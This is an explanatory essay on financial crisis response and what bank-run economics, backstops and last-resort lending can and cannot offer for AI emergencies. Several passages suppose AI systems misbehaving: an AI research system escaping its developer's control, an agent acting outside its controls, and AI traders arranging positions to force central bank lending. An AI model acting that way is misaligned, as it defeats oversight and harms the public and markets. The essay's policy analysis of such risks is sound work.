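# Financial crisis response as a model for fast-moving AI emergencies

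## Bank runs, emergency lenders and what counts as an AI emergency

Financial crisis response is the work that central banks, finance ministries and deposit insurers do to stop a financial panic before it damages the rest of the economy. In 2008, 2020 and 2023, American officials committed enormous sums within days, sometimes over a single weekend, with poor information and while still arguing about what the law allowed.

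Governments have begun to worry about a newer kind of fast-moving emergency, in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or a person misusing one, is about to cause severe harm. They have little experience with such emergencies, but finance is one of the few fields where officials have had to act that quickly more than once and have recorded what they did. It is less clear how far their experience applies to AI, because financial rescues rely heavily on money, which would do little to stop an AI system.

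### How a run works

A bank takes deposits that can be withdrawn at any time and lends most of the money out for years, as mortgages and business loans. It keeps only a little cash, which is enough on an ordinary day because few people want their money at once. In a run, many depositors or other creditors withdraw together, each fearing that the others will. Even a depositor who correctly believes the bank is sound has a reason to hurry, because early withdrawers get everything back and late ones may find the cash gone. Economists have put this point into a simple numerical model.

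A bank in this position is illiquid, meaning it cannot pay today even though its assets are worth more than its debts. An insolvent bank has debts larger than its assets, and waiting will not help it. In calm times an accountant can usually tell the two conditions apart, but a run can make an illiquid bank insolvent. To raise cash quickly, the bank sells loans and bonds to buyers who know it is in a hurry, and it gets less for them than it would have earned by keeping them. After enough of these losses its debts exceed its assets, even if the run began with a false rumor. The low prices also hurt other firms that own similar assets, which makes their creditors nervous too.

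Officials had to apply the distinction to two firms within two days in September 2008, when Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, and AIG, an insurer, were both running out of cash. In effect they treated AIG as illiquid and Lehman as past saving. Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, later explained the difference at a panel discussion transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ten Years On*. He said AIG's financial trading arm would have been beyond help by itself, but the company also owned profitable insurance businesses around the world that could serve as collateral, meaning property a lender may take if the borrower does not repay. Timothy Geithner, who ran the Federal Reserve's New York branch, told the same panel that Lehman was weaker and that no buyer came forward who could take on its risks, which left no way to lend.

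The line is harder to draw than that suggests. Geithner also recalled a deep conviction in January 2009 that the whole financial system was insolvent and would need at least another trillion dollars of capital. Banks raised $120 billion from private investors that year, and the system recovered. Nobody can say whether that conviction was wrong, because by then the government was guaranteeing so much bank debt that the guarantees had changed what the banks were worth.

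### Who responds in the United States

A lender of last resort is a central bank that lends to solvent but illiquid firms when nobody else will. The classic advice, from the nineteenth-century journalist Walter Bagehot, is to lend freely, against good collateral, at a penalty rate.

In the United States the lender of last resort is the Federal Reserve, or Fed, which cannot run out of dollars because it issues them. In normal times it lends to banks through a standing arrangement called the discount window. The Treasury, the finance ministry, can spend only what Congress has approved. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures bank deposits, currently up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, and takes over banks that fail. When a failure threatens the whole financial system, it may also protect larger deposits through a legal route called the systemic risk exception.

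Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act also lets the Fed lend to firms that are not banks in "unusual and exigent circumstances". Congress passed it in 1932 and narrowed it in 2010. Since then the Fed has needed the Treasury secretary's approval to use it and may lend only through programs open to many firms, so it can no longer arrange a loan for one company as it did for AIG.

These powers suited an older financial system. Andrew Metrick, a Yale economist, told a conference of crisis veterans that by 2008 firms outside traditional banking supplied more than half of the credit in the American economy (transcribed in the Brookings Institution's *Responding to the Global Financial Crisis*, 2018). Yet the FDIC, he said, had no tool for a failing firm that was not a bank, and the Fed could lend to one only in extreme circumstances. Bernanke told the same audience that when he became chairman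 in 2006 he asked for the handbook on financial crises. His staff gave him about four typed pages, with little in them beyond advice to open the discount window.

| Date | What happened | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| August 2007 | Losses on subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with weak credit) make lenders wary of banks and investment funds everywhere | The Fed makes it cheaper for banks to borrow from it |
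| March 2008 | A run brings down Bear Stearns, an investment bank | JPMorgan Chase buys it with help from the Fed, which uses Section 13(3) for the first time since the 1930s |
| September 2008 | Lehman Brothers files for bankruptcy on the 15th; investors flee money market funds, which savers had treated as being as safe as cash | The government takes over the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac; the Fed lends AIG $85 billion; the Treasury guarantees money market funds |
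| October 2008 | The panic spreads through banks worldwide | Congress approves $700 billion after first voting it down; central banks cut interest rates together; the Treasury puts capital into the nine largest banks |
| March 2020 | The pandemic closes economies, and investors sell even US government bonds to raise cash | The Fed cuts rates to near zero, buys bonds on a huge scale and revives emergency lending under Section 13(3) |
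| March 2023 | Silicon Valley Bank fails on the 10th after a run by its depositors | On the 12th the Treasury, the Fed and the FDIC announce that all its depositors will get their money |

### The insiders' account

Much of what outsiders know about the decisions of 2008 comes from the people who made them, including Bernanke, Geithner and Paulson (2019), who wrote a joint account of the crisis in *Firefighting*. Henry Paulson was Treasury secretary under George W. Bush, and Geithner succeeded him under Barack Obama. They describe 2008 as a classic panic, a run on the financial system that began with a loss of confidence in mortgages. Their central advice is about timing. Early in a crisis, they write, officials can hardly tell a minor problem from the start of a major one, and rescuing firms too quickly encourages bankers to take reckless risks, a problem known as moral hazard. Once the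 crisis plainly threatens the whole system, they think doing too little is far more dangerous than doing too much.

That may well be right, but the authors are judging their own work. They write that the damage would have been far worse without the rescues, which nobody can test. Paulson admitted as much at the Council on Foreign Relations, when he said of the takeover of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac that he could not prove a counterfactual. They also promise to explain why the government "couldn't" rescue Lehman. They assume it was unable to, though whether it was unable or unwilling is disputed. They are also making a policy argument, that the next crisis will be worse because Congress took away emergency powers after this one.

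But they concede that the response looked messy and inconsistent because it often was, and Geithner called the help for homeowners late, slow and too small. Their book is good evidence of what officials knew, feared and considered at the time, but much weaker evidence that their choices worked.

### What counts as an AI emergency

Researchers have not agreed on what counts as an AI emergency. An early paper, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), discusses "time-sensitive" threats to national security and works through three scenarios. In the first, a system that is automating AI research escapes its developer's control. In the second, a foreign state steals the weights of a powerful model, the learned numbers that are all a thief needs to run it. In the third, a publicly released model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons turn out to be easy to remove.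 For the first scenario, the paper recommends that the government halt the system's development, secure its weights and bring AI and security experts together within 48 hours of seeing the warning signs.

Their paper and later work suggest defining an AI emergency by three conditions. An AI system or its misuse is causing or about to cause severe harm, the harm is coming within hours or days, and a response in that time can still change the outcome.

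*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) uses "emergency" for something like mass-casualty misuse or a loss of control over an AI system, and sets the minimum for an AI catastrophe at dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. California's law on the most capable AI models, SB 53, has a similar threshold of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) objects that thresholds this high miss harms of moderate severity, such as a data breach that causes documented distress among 10,000 people. That is a fair objection for a reporting rule, but a high bar makes sense for an emergency, which calls for exceptional powers and for officials to drop everything else.

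A more serious difficulty is that many rules apply only after harm has happened. Gomez and colleagues point out that under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if death, injury or property damage follows. They favor acting earlier when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the cause and the damage. Public health already has a rule of this sort, which requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox to the World Health Organization.

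The requirement that a response can still change the outcome excludes more cases than it seems to, because nobody can recall model weights that have leaked or that a developer has published for anyone to download and run (an open-weight model). Wasil and colleagues therefore focus mostly on prevention for those scenarios. Once a dangerous model is out of its developer's control, an order to the developer achieves little, and the response has to target the harm itself, for example by screening purchases of materials for biological weapons.

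In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) rated 13 things a government might need to do in an AI crisis, such as containing a model or verifying what a company reports. They asked whether a competent government could do each one in time without specific preparation, and for all but one the answer was mostly no. The ratings are the research team's own, with at most two per item, and the team considers them tentative. If they are roughly right, an event that a prepared government could treat as an emergency could simply be a disaster for an unprepared one.

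Most AI incidents fall well short of this definition. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) collects the definitions in use, and the AI Incident Database, a public catalog, has one of the broadest: any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Three kinds of event are easy to confuse with an emergency:

- **A slow harm** can be grave without being urgent. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 people who use ChatGPT in a given week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Gomez and colleagues call this a standing condition, since it has no clear beginning or end. A sudden jump in the number could still be an emergency.
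- **A product fault** may need a fix within the hour and yet do limited damage. Security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents (systems that take actions with tools over many steps and with little human input), and found about 1.5 million access tokens. Gomez and colleagues rated the actual harm as low, although someone could have used those tokens to do far worse.
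- **A fall in AI share prices** is a financial event. It could ruin investors and even set off a run, but then the Fed and the Treasury would be dealing with the sort of trouble their tools are for.

One borderline case is the sexualized images that users of the Grok chatbot made of people who had not consented, some of them minors. At the peak, users were making some 6,700 an hour. No one image would meet any threshold for catastrophe, but together they did severe harm quickly, and the company could have stopped it by switching off a feature. The case therefore comes close to an emergency if officials count the images as one event. SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for adding up separate outputs.

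The Federal Reserve can make emergency loans in "unusual and exigent" circumstances. That test is vague, but the law is clear about who decides, and normally at least five of the Fed's governors must vote for the lending. AI emergencies have more precise numerical criteria, but it is less clear who has the authority to declare one. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, notes that California, New York and the European Union require companies to report AI incidents, but no US federal plan governs the response when a system crosses a dangerous threshold. China added AI security incidents to its national emergency plan in February 2025, alongside earthquakes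 and infectious disease. The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026) calls it the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis.

None of these plans has a resource comparable to the Fed's supply of dollars. A run is a sudden demand for cash, and the Fed can create cash in any amount, so its lending can end a panic that argument cannot. Even so, money did not solve every problem in 2008. Geithner remembered the weeks before Congress approved the $700 billion as the hardest, because the Fed had already gone far beyond ordinary last-resort lending and it was not enough. Officials also made announcements, held back bad news, closed institutions, called their counterparts abroad and hired private firms to do work that the government could not. Some of those methods worked only because a lender with unlimited money stood behind them, while others might have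 worked without one. Planning for AI emergencies requires working out which methods belong in each group.

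## How a large enough promise can stop a run

Officials have sometimes stopped a panic with an announcement and little spending. On March 23, 2020, the Fed announced that it would buy the bonds of large American companies. According to *Whatever It Takes?* (Haddad, Moreira and Muir, 2023), those bonds gained between $500 billion and $1 trillion in value almost immediately. The Fed ended up buying less than $15 billion of them.

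A backstop is a public promise to lend, buy or guarantee if private parties stop doing so. An overwhelming announcement is a backstop so large and credible that whoever makes it hardly has to use it. Unlike ordinary spending, it works before money changes hands, by changing what people expect and therefore what they do. Reassurance also tries to change expectations, but a finance minister who only says the banks are sound risks just his reputation, while one who guarantees their deposits has to pay if he is wrong.

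### The arithmetic of a run

The standard explanation of why a large enough promise can stop a run is a 1983 model by the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig. Diamond restated it in *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (2007) with numbers small enough to check by hand.

One hundred people each deposit 1 in a bank, which puts the 100 into long-term assets. Each unit pays 2 if the bank holds it to the end and 1 if the bank cashes it in early. A quarter of the depositors will need their money early, but nobody knows in advance which ones. The bank offers every depositor a choice of 1.28 early or about 1.81 later. Someone who invested alone would get 1 early or 2 later, which is slightly better on average (1.75 against 1.68). People who dislike risk still prefer the bank's terms, because they get more if they turn out to need their money early.

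If only those 25 people withdraw early, the bank cashes in 32 units to pay them. The other 68 units grow to 136, which the 75 patient depositors share at about 1.81 each, and everyone gets what the bank offered.

A run can start when patient depositors expect other patient depositors to withdraw. The bank has to cash in 1.28 units for each person who withdraws early, and each of those units would have been worth 2 to the people who waited. If n people withdraw early, the remaining 100 − n share 2 × (100 − 1.28n). Waiting pays more than withdrawing only if each share is above 1.28, which requires n to be below 56.25.

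| Early withdrawals | Units the bank cashes in | Value left for those who wait | Each of them gets | Better choice for a patient depositor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32 | 136 | 1.81 | Wait |
| 50 | 64 | 72 | 1.44 | Wait |
| 56 | 71.7 | 56.6 | 1.29 | Wait, just |
| 57 | 73 | 54.1 | 1.26 | Withdraw |
| 70 | 89.6 | 20.8 | 0.69 | Withdraw |
| 79 | All 100 | 0 | 0 | Withdraw |

The model therefore has two outcomes, and each one confirms the belief that led to it. If everyone expects 25 withdrawals, 25 people withdraw. If everyone expects a run, everyone tries to withdraw, and the bank pays out 100 in total instead of 168, even though all its assets were good.

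A depositor who expects 27 withdrawals has no reason to join them, so a few nervous customers cannot start a run. Most depositors have to change their minds together, and Diamond argued that this takes a signal that nearly everyone sees and believes the others have seen. A newspaper story can be such a signal even if many readers know it is false. He also thought banks were sensible to have large lobbies, because a line that reaches the street looks like a run to people walking past.

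To stop a run, officials have to convince depositors, and each depositor has to know that the others are convinced too. A public announcement can achieve this, but private assurances to the largest customers would not.

### What a guarantee changes

Suppose the government promises that every depositor will get 1.28 early or 1.81 later, no matter how many people withdraw. A patient depositor now does better by waiting, regardless of what the others do. Only the 25 people who need cash withdraw, the bank pays everyone from its own assets, and the guarantee costs the government nothing.

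The promise has to cover the worst case, though. If all 100 depositors withdrew early, the bank would owe 128 and have 100, so the government would have to supply the missing 28. Diamond argues that a government can do this because it can tax, while a private insurer might fail in the same run. A smaller promise would leave the run possible. To extend his example, suppose the government offered to add at most 10 to what the waiting depositors share. The tipping point would move from 56 withdrawals to 64, but a depositor who expected 70 would still run, because the 30 who waited would get only about 1.03 each.

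Diamond's example also assumes that the bank's assets are good, which a government cannot count on. Suppose each unit is worth 1 at the end instead of 2. After the usual 25 withdrawals, the bank has 68 left and owes the other depositors 136, so a government that has guaranteed the deposits must pay 68 even though nobody ran. The guarantee prevents a run in both cases, but it is free only if the bank is illiquid and not insolvent, because the government has to cover an insolvent bank's losses.

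In practice, a promise of this kind has four requirements. Whoever makes it must be able to pay in the worst case and have the legal authority to do so. People must believe that whoever made the promise will still be willing to pay when the time comes. And fear must be driving the harm, so that the harm shrinks when people calm down. A computer program copying itself from machine to machine would not stop spreading because people were calmer.

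### The Fed and corporate bonds, 2020

The corporate bond market of March 2020 met all four requirements. Investment-grade bonds, issued by the companies least likely to default, lost about 20 percent of their value, roughly as much as the stock market lost over the same three weeks. *When Selling Becomes Viral* (Haddad, Moreira and Muir, 2021) compared the bonds with credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a company fails to repay, to find out how much of the loss reflected fear of default. If the bonds had moved in line with the swaps, they would have lost only about 6 percent.

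Google had nearly $120 billion in cash, far more than it owed. Yet the extra interest that investors demanded on one of its bonds rose from about 0.25 percentage points to about 1.5, while the price of insuring against its default barely moved. The most likely explanation, according to Haddad and colleagues, is that mutual funds and other investors needed cash quickly and sold what they had while the dealers who normally buy bonds held back, in effect a run on the bond market.

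Under Section 13(3), the Fed set up one facility to buy new bonds from companies and another to buy existing bonds, and funds that hold them, from investors. The New York Fed would lend to a special company that did the buying, and the Treasury would provide capital to absorb the first losses. The bonds had to be investment-grade and come from American companies, and existing bonds had to mature within five years. On April 9 the Fed raised the ceiling on its credit facilities from less than $300 billion to $850 billion and allowed some riskier bonds.

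Haddad and colleagues measured the effect with an event study, which records how far prices move in a short window around an announcement. They used exchange-traded funds that hold hundreds of bonds, because a single bond may not trade for hours. The Fed made its announcement at 8:00 a.m., before the exchange opened, so they compared the previous closing price with the opening price. The investment-grade fund opened about 6 percent higher. Stocks and high-yield bonds, which are riskier than investment-grade bonds, hardly moved. After the April 9 announcement, which did include some high-yield bonds, high-yield bonds also gained about 6 percent.

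Haddad and colleagues found no visible effect on corporate bond prices from the loans the Fed had offered to dealers earlier in March, or from its later purchases of investment-grade bond funds.

Boyarchenko, Kovner and Shachar (2020), in *It's What You Say and What You Buy*, measured spreads in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). A spread is the extra yield on a corporate bond over a comparable government bond. Other news could have lifted the whole market that week, so they compared bonds the Fed had said it could buy with bonds it had not. They worked at the New York Fed, which ran the facilities, so they were in a sense evaluating their own employer.

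Spreads fell by more than 90 basis points on average in the three days around the March announcement, and the spreads of highly rated eligible bonds fell by about 50 more. Eligible bonds also improved by about 50 basis points more than ineligible bonds from the same company, where the main difference was often whether a bond had less than five years to run. This comparison is better evidence of the announcement's effect than a rise in the whole market, because news about the company or the economy should have affected both bonds.

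When the Fed bought a bond, its spread fell by only about 6 basis points more than the spreads of other bonds. Purchases through funds had no clear effect on spreads, which is consistent with what Haddad and colleagues found. Companies were again borrowing heavily from private investors well before the facility for new bonds opened at the end of June, and almost no companies used it.

### How much of the promise was real

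In a later study, Haddad, Moreira and Muir used option prices to test whether the Fed had restored confidence almost regardless of the amount behind its promise. A put option pays its owner if a price falls below a set level, so the prices of many such contracts can be used to infer how likely investors think each future price is. By comparing option prices just before and just after the announcement, they estimated how much help investors expected in good and bad conditions.

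Investors expected the Fed to add about 35 percent to bond prices if prices would otherwise have fallen 30 percent, but only about 1 percent if prices would otherwise have risen 10 percent. Slightly more than half of the immediate price rise came from the additional support investors expected if conditions got worse.

Converting these percentages into purchases requires an assumption about how much buying moves prices. If the effect is at the high end of other researchers' estimates, investors expected the Fed to buy about $500 billion of bonds in the bad case, $80 billion if prices stayed the same, and $16 billion if prices rose by 10%. The last figure is close to what the Fed bought. If the effect is smaller, the expected purchases were larger.

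The Fed's promise cost little partly because conditions improved, and the promise helped improve them. Investors still valued it as a commitment that could have run to hundreds of billions of dollars. A government that made the same announcement without the means to provide that much would have been bluffing, and prices probably would not have risen as much.

### Draghi's promise, 2012

Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank (ECB), made the best-known promise of this kind on July 26, 2012, when he said the bank would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. Investors had been demanding high interest rates from Spain, Italy and other governments because they feared a default or a breakup of the currency. High rates made both more likely, so the fear was partly self-fulfilling. The ECB can create euros without limit, so the only doubts were whether it was willing to support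 governments in this way and whether European law allowed it.

Draghi gave no details in the speech. The ECB announced a program on August 2 and published its terms on September 6. It would buy government bonds maturing in one to three years, but only from countries that accepted the conditions of a European rescue program. Dominguez and Foschi (2024), in *Whatever-It-Takes Policymaking during the Pandemic*, cite an estimate that each of the three announcements lowered government borrowing costs across the euro area by an average of 34 to 63 basis points. The ECB never bought a bond under the program, so Dominguez and Foschi call it an extreme example of a pure announcement effect.

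Draghi's remark moved markets, but option prices suggest that the details mattered too. This differs from a short account from Simon Business School, which credits the remark alone with bringing down yields across Europe. Expected support in bad conditions explained about 9 percent of the market's response to the speech and 37 percent of its response to the August announcement. These figures are rough because Haddad and colleagues had to use options on European shares, as no suitable options on the bonds themselves existed. But they fit the idea that investors believed Draghi more once he had a plan.

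The conditions probably helped as well. A promise to buy any government's bonds however that government behaved would have been hard to keep, since voters and courts in northern Europe would have fought it. Opponents challenged the program before Germany's constitutional court, but the promise had already had most of its effect by the time the European Court of Justice upheld the program in 2015.

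### Paulson's bazooka, 2008

Henry Paulson tried something similar in July 2008, when investors were losing confidence in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which owned or guaranteed roughly $5 trillion of American mortgages. He asked Congress for the power to lend to the companies and buy their shares, with no fixed dollar limit. He told senators that if people know you have a bazooka, "you may not have to take it out". Congress passed the law at the end of the month, and Paulson had to use the power by September.

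On September 7 the government took over both companies, and the Treasury promised each of them up to $100 billion. By 2012 it had put in nearly $190 billion.

Paulson had the capacity to act and, from the end of July, the authority. But he had not committed himself to using it, and he said that summer that he had no plans to do so. Lenders to the two companies could hope for a rescue but did not know its terms. Shareholders had less to hope for, because a Treasury investment would probably make their shares nearly worthless, so a larger power to invest arguably gave them a reason to sell.

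The losses were also real, because house prices were falling and borrowers were defaulting. It is impossible to say whether a firmer promise in July would have been cheaper. It might have spared officials the September emergency, but it could not have made the losses much smaller.

### Ireland's guarantee, 2008

Three weeks after that takeover, Ireland made a promise that people did believe. Its banks were losing deposits quickly, and Anglo Irish Bank, a large lender to property developers, was close to running out of cash. On the night of September 29 to 30, the government decided to guarantee nearly all the debts of the country's main banks for two years, including deposits and much of what the banks owed to bondholders. The guarantee covered about €440 billion, more than twice Ireland's annual economic output.

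Ireland's guarantee worked at first, and money flowed back into its banks. The government had assumed the banks were solvent and only short of cash, but they had lent enormous sums against property whose price was collapsing. Over the next few years the state put about €64 billion into them. In 2010 its budget deficit reached roughly a third of national output, and that November it had to agree to an €85 billion rescue package with the European Union and the International Monetary Fund, funded partly from Ireland's own reserves.

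Unlike the Fed or the ECB, Ireland could not create the money it had promised, because it had given up its own currency for the euro. The guarantee relied on taxpayers in a country of fewer than five million people. The model's 28 units of outside money also come from taxes, but the model assumes that the government can always raise them.

Defenders of Ireland's guarantee argue that without it at least one bank might not have opened the next morning, and that the failure could have brought down the others. That is plausible, and the state would have had to protect ordinary depositors in any case. But it did not have to protect so many bondholders, and this is a stronger objection than opposing any guarantee at all. Bondholders without a guarantee would have been free to flee, but those who stayed could have shared the losses.

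A promise can also fail to stop a run if it addresses the wrong fear. A Cato Institute essay critical of Diamond and Dybvig cites the historian Barrie Wigmore's account of the 1933 run, according to which many people who withdrew their money thought their banks were sound. They wanted gold because they expected the incoming president, Franklin Roosevelt, to devalue the dollar. A guarantee that paid them in dollars would have done little to change their minds.

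### What announcement studies can and cannot show

Event studies are good for testing whether an announcement moved a price. If the price jumps within minutes of the announcement and similar prices do not, the announcement probably caused the jump. It is much harder to tell from that jump how well the policy worked.

Price movements are an imperfect measure of a policy's effect because prices respond only to surprises. In March 2020 the Fed also promised to buy government bonds, and it bought more than $1 trillion of them within three weeks. The announcements moved yields far less, for their size, than similar ones in 2008 and 2009. Haddad and colleagues think investors had learned from the earlier crisis and already expected the purchases. A small price reaction can therefore mean either that a policy is useless or that everyone was counting on it.

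A large reaction, by contrast, can make the spending look more effective than it was. Dividing the gain in corporate bonds by the $15 billion that the Fed spent suggests that each dollar raised their value by more than $30. But investors were also responding to the purchases they expected if conditions worsened, so the $15 billion leaves out most of what the Fed had promised.

Central banks also tend to make their biggest promises when markets are at their worst, so some of the recovery might have happened anyway or might be due to other measures announced the same week. Dominguez and Foschi tried to allow for this by matching announcements that 22 central banks made in similar circumstances in 2020 and 2021, then comparing open-ended promises with those that had a stated limit. A bank's first open-ended promise lowered the yield on ten-year government bonds by more than a limited one did,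 while later promises added little. Their February 2024 working paper gives the difference as 25 basis points, but another version of its abstract, on the National Bureau of Economic Research website, gives it as 47. Both versions find an effect in the same direction, but its size is too uncertain to plan around.

Comparing eligible and ineligible bonds deals with the problem better, but it measures only the advantage of being on the Fed's list. It misses any benefit or harm common to all bonds.

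Bond prices also reflect only what bond traders believe. In the survey experiment *Does Policy Communication during Covid Work?*, researchers gave random groups of American households information about what the Fed and the government were doing in the pandemic. The information did not change their beliefs or spending plans. An announcement can apparently stop selling by professional investors within minutes yet have no effect on the wider public. In a bank run, the public is withdrawing the money, so officials would need to reach people who do not follow the Fed. Even when bond prices recover, the benefit to the economy is uncertain because, as Boyarchenko and colleagues point out, companies may use the money they raise to repay other debts or build up cash.

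### The objection about later risk-taking

Critics of these promises worry most about their effects after the panic. If investors learn that the Fed will step in whenever the bond market collapses, they have less reason to be careful about what they buy, and companies can borrow more cheaply than their risks justify. Bernanke, Geithner and Paulson acknowledged this moral hazard in their own rescues.

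Some evidence supports this. Before the pandemic, the crash risk that investors saw in corporate bonds rose and fell with the risk they saw in the stock market. Haddad and colleagues found that this connection disappeared after April 2020. Spreads on investment-grade bonds fell to their lowest level since at least 2010, even though the prices of stock options still implied considerable danger. Other researchers found that companies were issuing unusually large amounts of debt. Haddad, Moreira and Muir described bond prices as persistently distorted in their 2023 draft, but in the published version (2025) they wrote more cautiously that the promises "alter" prices and risk.

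The caution is reasonable, since low spreads have many causes. The end of the program doesn't provide much evidence either. When the Treasury secretary announced in November 2020 that the facilities would close, the spreads of eligible bonds rose by less than 2 basis points. Boyarchenko and colleagues thought the market probably no longer needed the support, but they could not rule out that investors expected the Fed to come back in the next crisis.

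Diamond responds to the general objection by arguing that guarantees need good regulation alongside them, so that banks cannot gamble with money the government has insured. Regulating banks, which have supervisors, is easier than regulating everyone who might buy or issue a corporate bond. The Fed could instead limit how much it promises, which would leave investors with more of the risk. But in a panic, worry about what happens once the Fed reaches its limit may be enough to keep investors selling.

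## Why a lender of last resort has no equivalent in most AI emergencies

When the Fed lends to a bank in a run, it relies on four premises. The harm comes mainly from what people believe. The missing resource is dollars, and the Fed can create as many as anyone needs. The bank is easy to identify, wants help and can offer collateral. If the Fed makes a mistake, money can repair it later. These premises sometimes fail in finance too, but in most AI emergencies several fail at once.

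### Testing the premises

False beliefs can do great damage. In 1814 a man in uniform arrived at an inn in Dover with news that Napoleon was dead, and the London market rose until the hoax unraveled. Jon Danielsson (2026), in the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a convincing deepfake, an AI-made imitation of real video or audio, could now start a bank run within seconds, before anyone could check the report. A lender of last resort can stop the run without knowing whether the report is true, by lending the bank enough cash to pay everyone who asks. Lending can't stop malicious software or pathogens, because they harm even people who have never heard of them.

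Only the issuer of a currency can create it without limit. Ireland could not print the euros it promised in 2008. In an AI emergency, the shortage might be of vaccine, replacement transformers, or engineers who understand a damaged control system. A central bank can create dollars in an afternoon, but these would take longer to obtain, even with enough money.

Collateral protects the lender and also provides a rough test of solvency, because a firm with nothing worth pledging is probably insolvent, not just short of cash. The test only works on a borrower who asks for a loan. Someone who has stolen a model's weights does not want help, and an AI agent that has escaped its controls has nothing to pledge.

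Last-resort lending assumes that money can make up for mistakes afterward, which matters most when there is little time. The Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), a paper for the Kansas City Fed's Jackson Hole conference, that central banks have to act so fast, and knowing so little, that they struggle to tell illiquid firms from insolvent ones. They can act anyway because a bad loan loses money, which taxpayers, shareholders or other banks can cover later. Money can't recover stolen model weights or the lives lost to a biological weapon. The assumption holds up better when officials overreact. A government that wrongly suspends a harmless AI product can compensate the company, although it may have no good way to compensate patients if a hospital relied on the product.

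Five cases give very different results:

| Case | Does belief drive the harm? | Can a rescuer create what is missing? | Is there an identifiable, willing party with collateral? | Can money repair a mistake? | What money does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bank run sped up by trading or deposit-moving AI | Mostly | Yes: dollars | Usually | Yes | Stops the run, if it arrives in time |
| A collapse of AI investment | Partly, but some expected profits may never come | Cash yes, profits no | Yes, but the collateral may be losing value | Mostly | Protects banks and the wider economy |
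| An AI-aided attack on power or payments | Not at first, though panic may follow | No: the shortage is of equipment, staff and working software | The victims, but not the attacker | Partly | Pays for repair |
| An agent acting outside its developer's control | No | No | Perhaps the developer, but not the agent | Only some of the damage | Compensates victims, but does not stop the agent |
| A dangerous open-weight model already downloaded | No | No | No | No | Pays for defenses, but cannot recall the model |

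### Runs at machine speed

An ordinary run already rewards whoever leaves first, and AI could make leaving much quicker. When a shock hits, a financial firm can keep its positions or even buy more, or it can run by selling and calling in its loans. Holding on is profitable if the shock passes. If a crisis follows, the first to sell gets the best price and the last may go bankrupt. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank moved first and lost little, while Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion and Nomura $2.87 billion.

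Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) used a game-theoretic model to study how AI affects a bank's choice to run or stay in a crisis. They found that AI amplifies existing weaknesses in the financial system, such as heavy borrowing and a shortage of ready cash. A bank's AI steadies the market if it judges a shock harmless, but if it decides to run, a crisis that once took days or weeks could take minutes or hours, and banks that use the same few models may all run together.

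Officials who need a weekend to agree on a rescue would then be too late, and an AI that predicts the delay has more reason to sell. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) therefore advise central banks to set up triggered facilities, which start lending automatically when a preset condition is met, and to link their own AI systems directly to those of private firms. Before selling anything, a bank's AI would have confirmation that cash was available. The central bank would still be acting as a lender of last resort, but it would have decided in advance when to lend.

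Trading programs may not respond to such an offer as human depositors do. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which AI investors each decided whether to take their money out of a fund. The investors that used Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error from payoffs, all withdrew even when the fund was strong enough to survive a full run. Each default in training had lowered the value they put on staying, so they ended up avoiding good funds as well as bad ones.

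Investors built on large language models never withdrew from a healthy fund. When the fund was in middling condition and a run was possible but not certain, however, identical models with identical instructions formed different expectations of what the others would do, and their withdrawals became hard to predict. Giving each investor its own imprecise information about the fund's condition led the language models to act alike but had no effect on the Q-learners. An announcement might therefore fail to stop a machine-speed run, because a program that learns only from payoffs might have to go through several rescues before it behaved as if a rescue were likely. But Anand and colleagues did not test a guarantee, and their investors were much simpler than a real bank.

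Brunnermeier thinks AI traders could learn a central bank's habits well enough to arrange their positions so that it has to lend, even when the real trouble is insolvency. Officials might recognize the manipulation only afterward. A published trigger would give such traders a target, and keeping it vague would not help much, because AI can infer unstated rules from past behavior. He prefers simple, strict rules, with genuine randomness within announced limits where some uncertainty is useful. His paper is openly speculative, but a triggered facility could follow its advice. Charging a penalty rate and requiring good collateral would also make it less profitable to set off the trigger on purpose. It would still be hard to find a trigger that is simple enough to resist manipulation and goes off only in a real panic.

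### If AI investment collapses

Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo Global Management told the European Central Bank's annual meeting that AI would affect financial stability whether it overdelivered or underdelivered, according to Cyber Daily's *AI could disrupt the economy, regardless of whether it booms or crashes* (2026). If AI underdelivers, the fear is that companies have borrowed and spent far more than it will earn.

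*After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali 2026), a report for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, compares the AI industry's revenue with what it needs. J.P. Morgan analysts expect $5 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure over five years and estimate that the industry needs $650 billion a year in revenue to justify it. The consultancy Bain puts the figure at $2 trillion. In 2025, the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic had revenue of $13 billion and $4 billion. Revenue has since grown very quickly. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. The gap is smaller than it looked when Ramzanali wrote, but it is still large.

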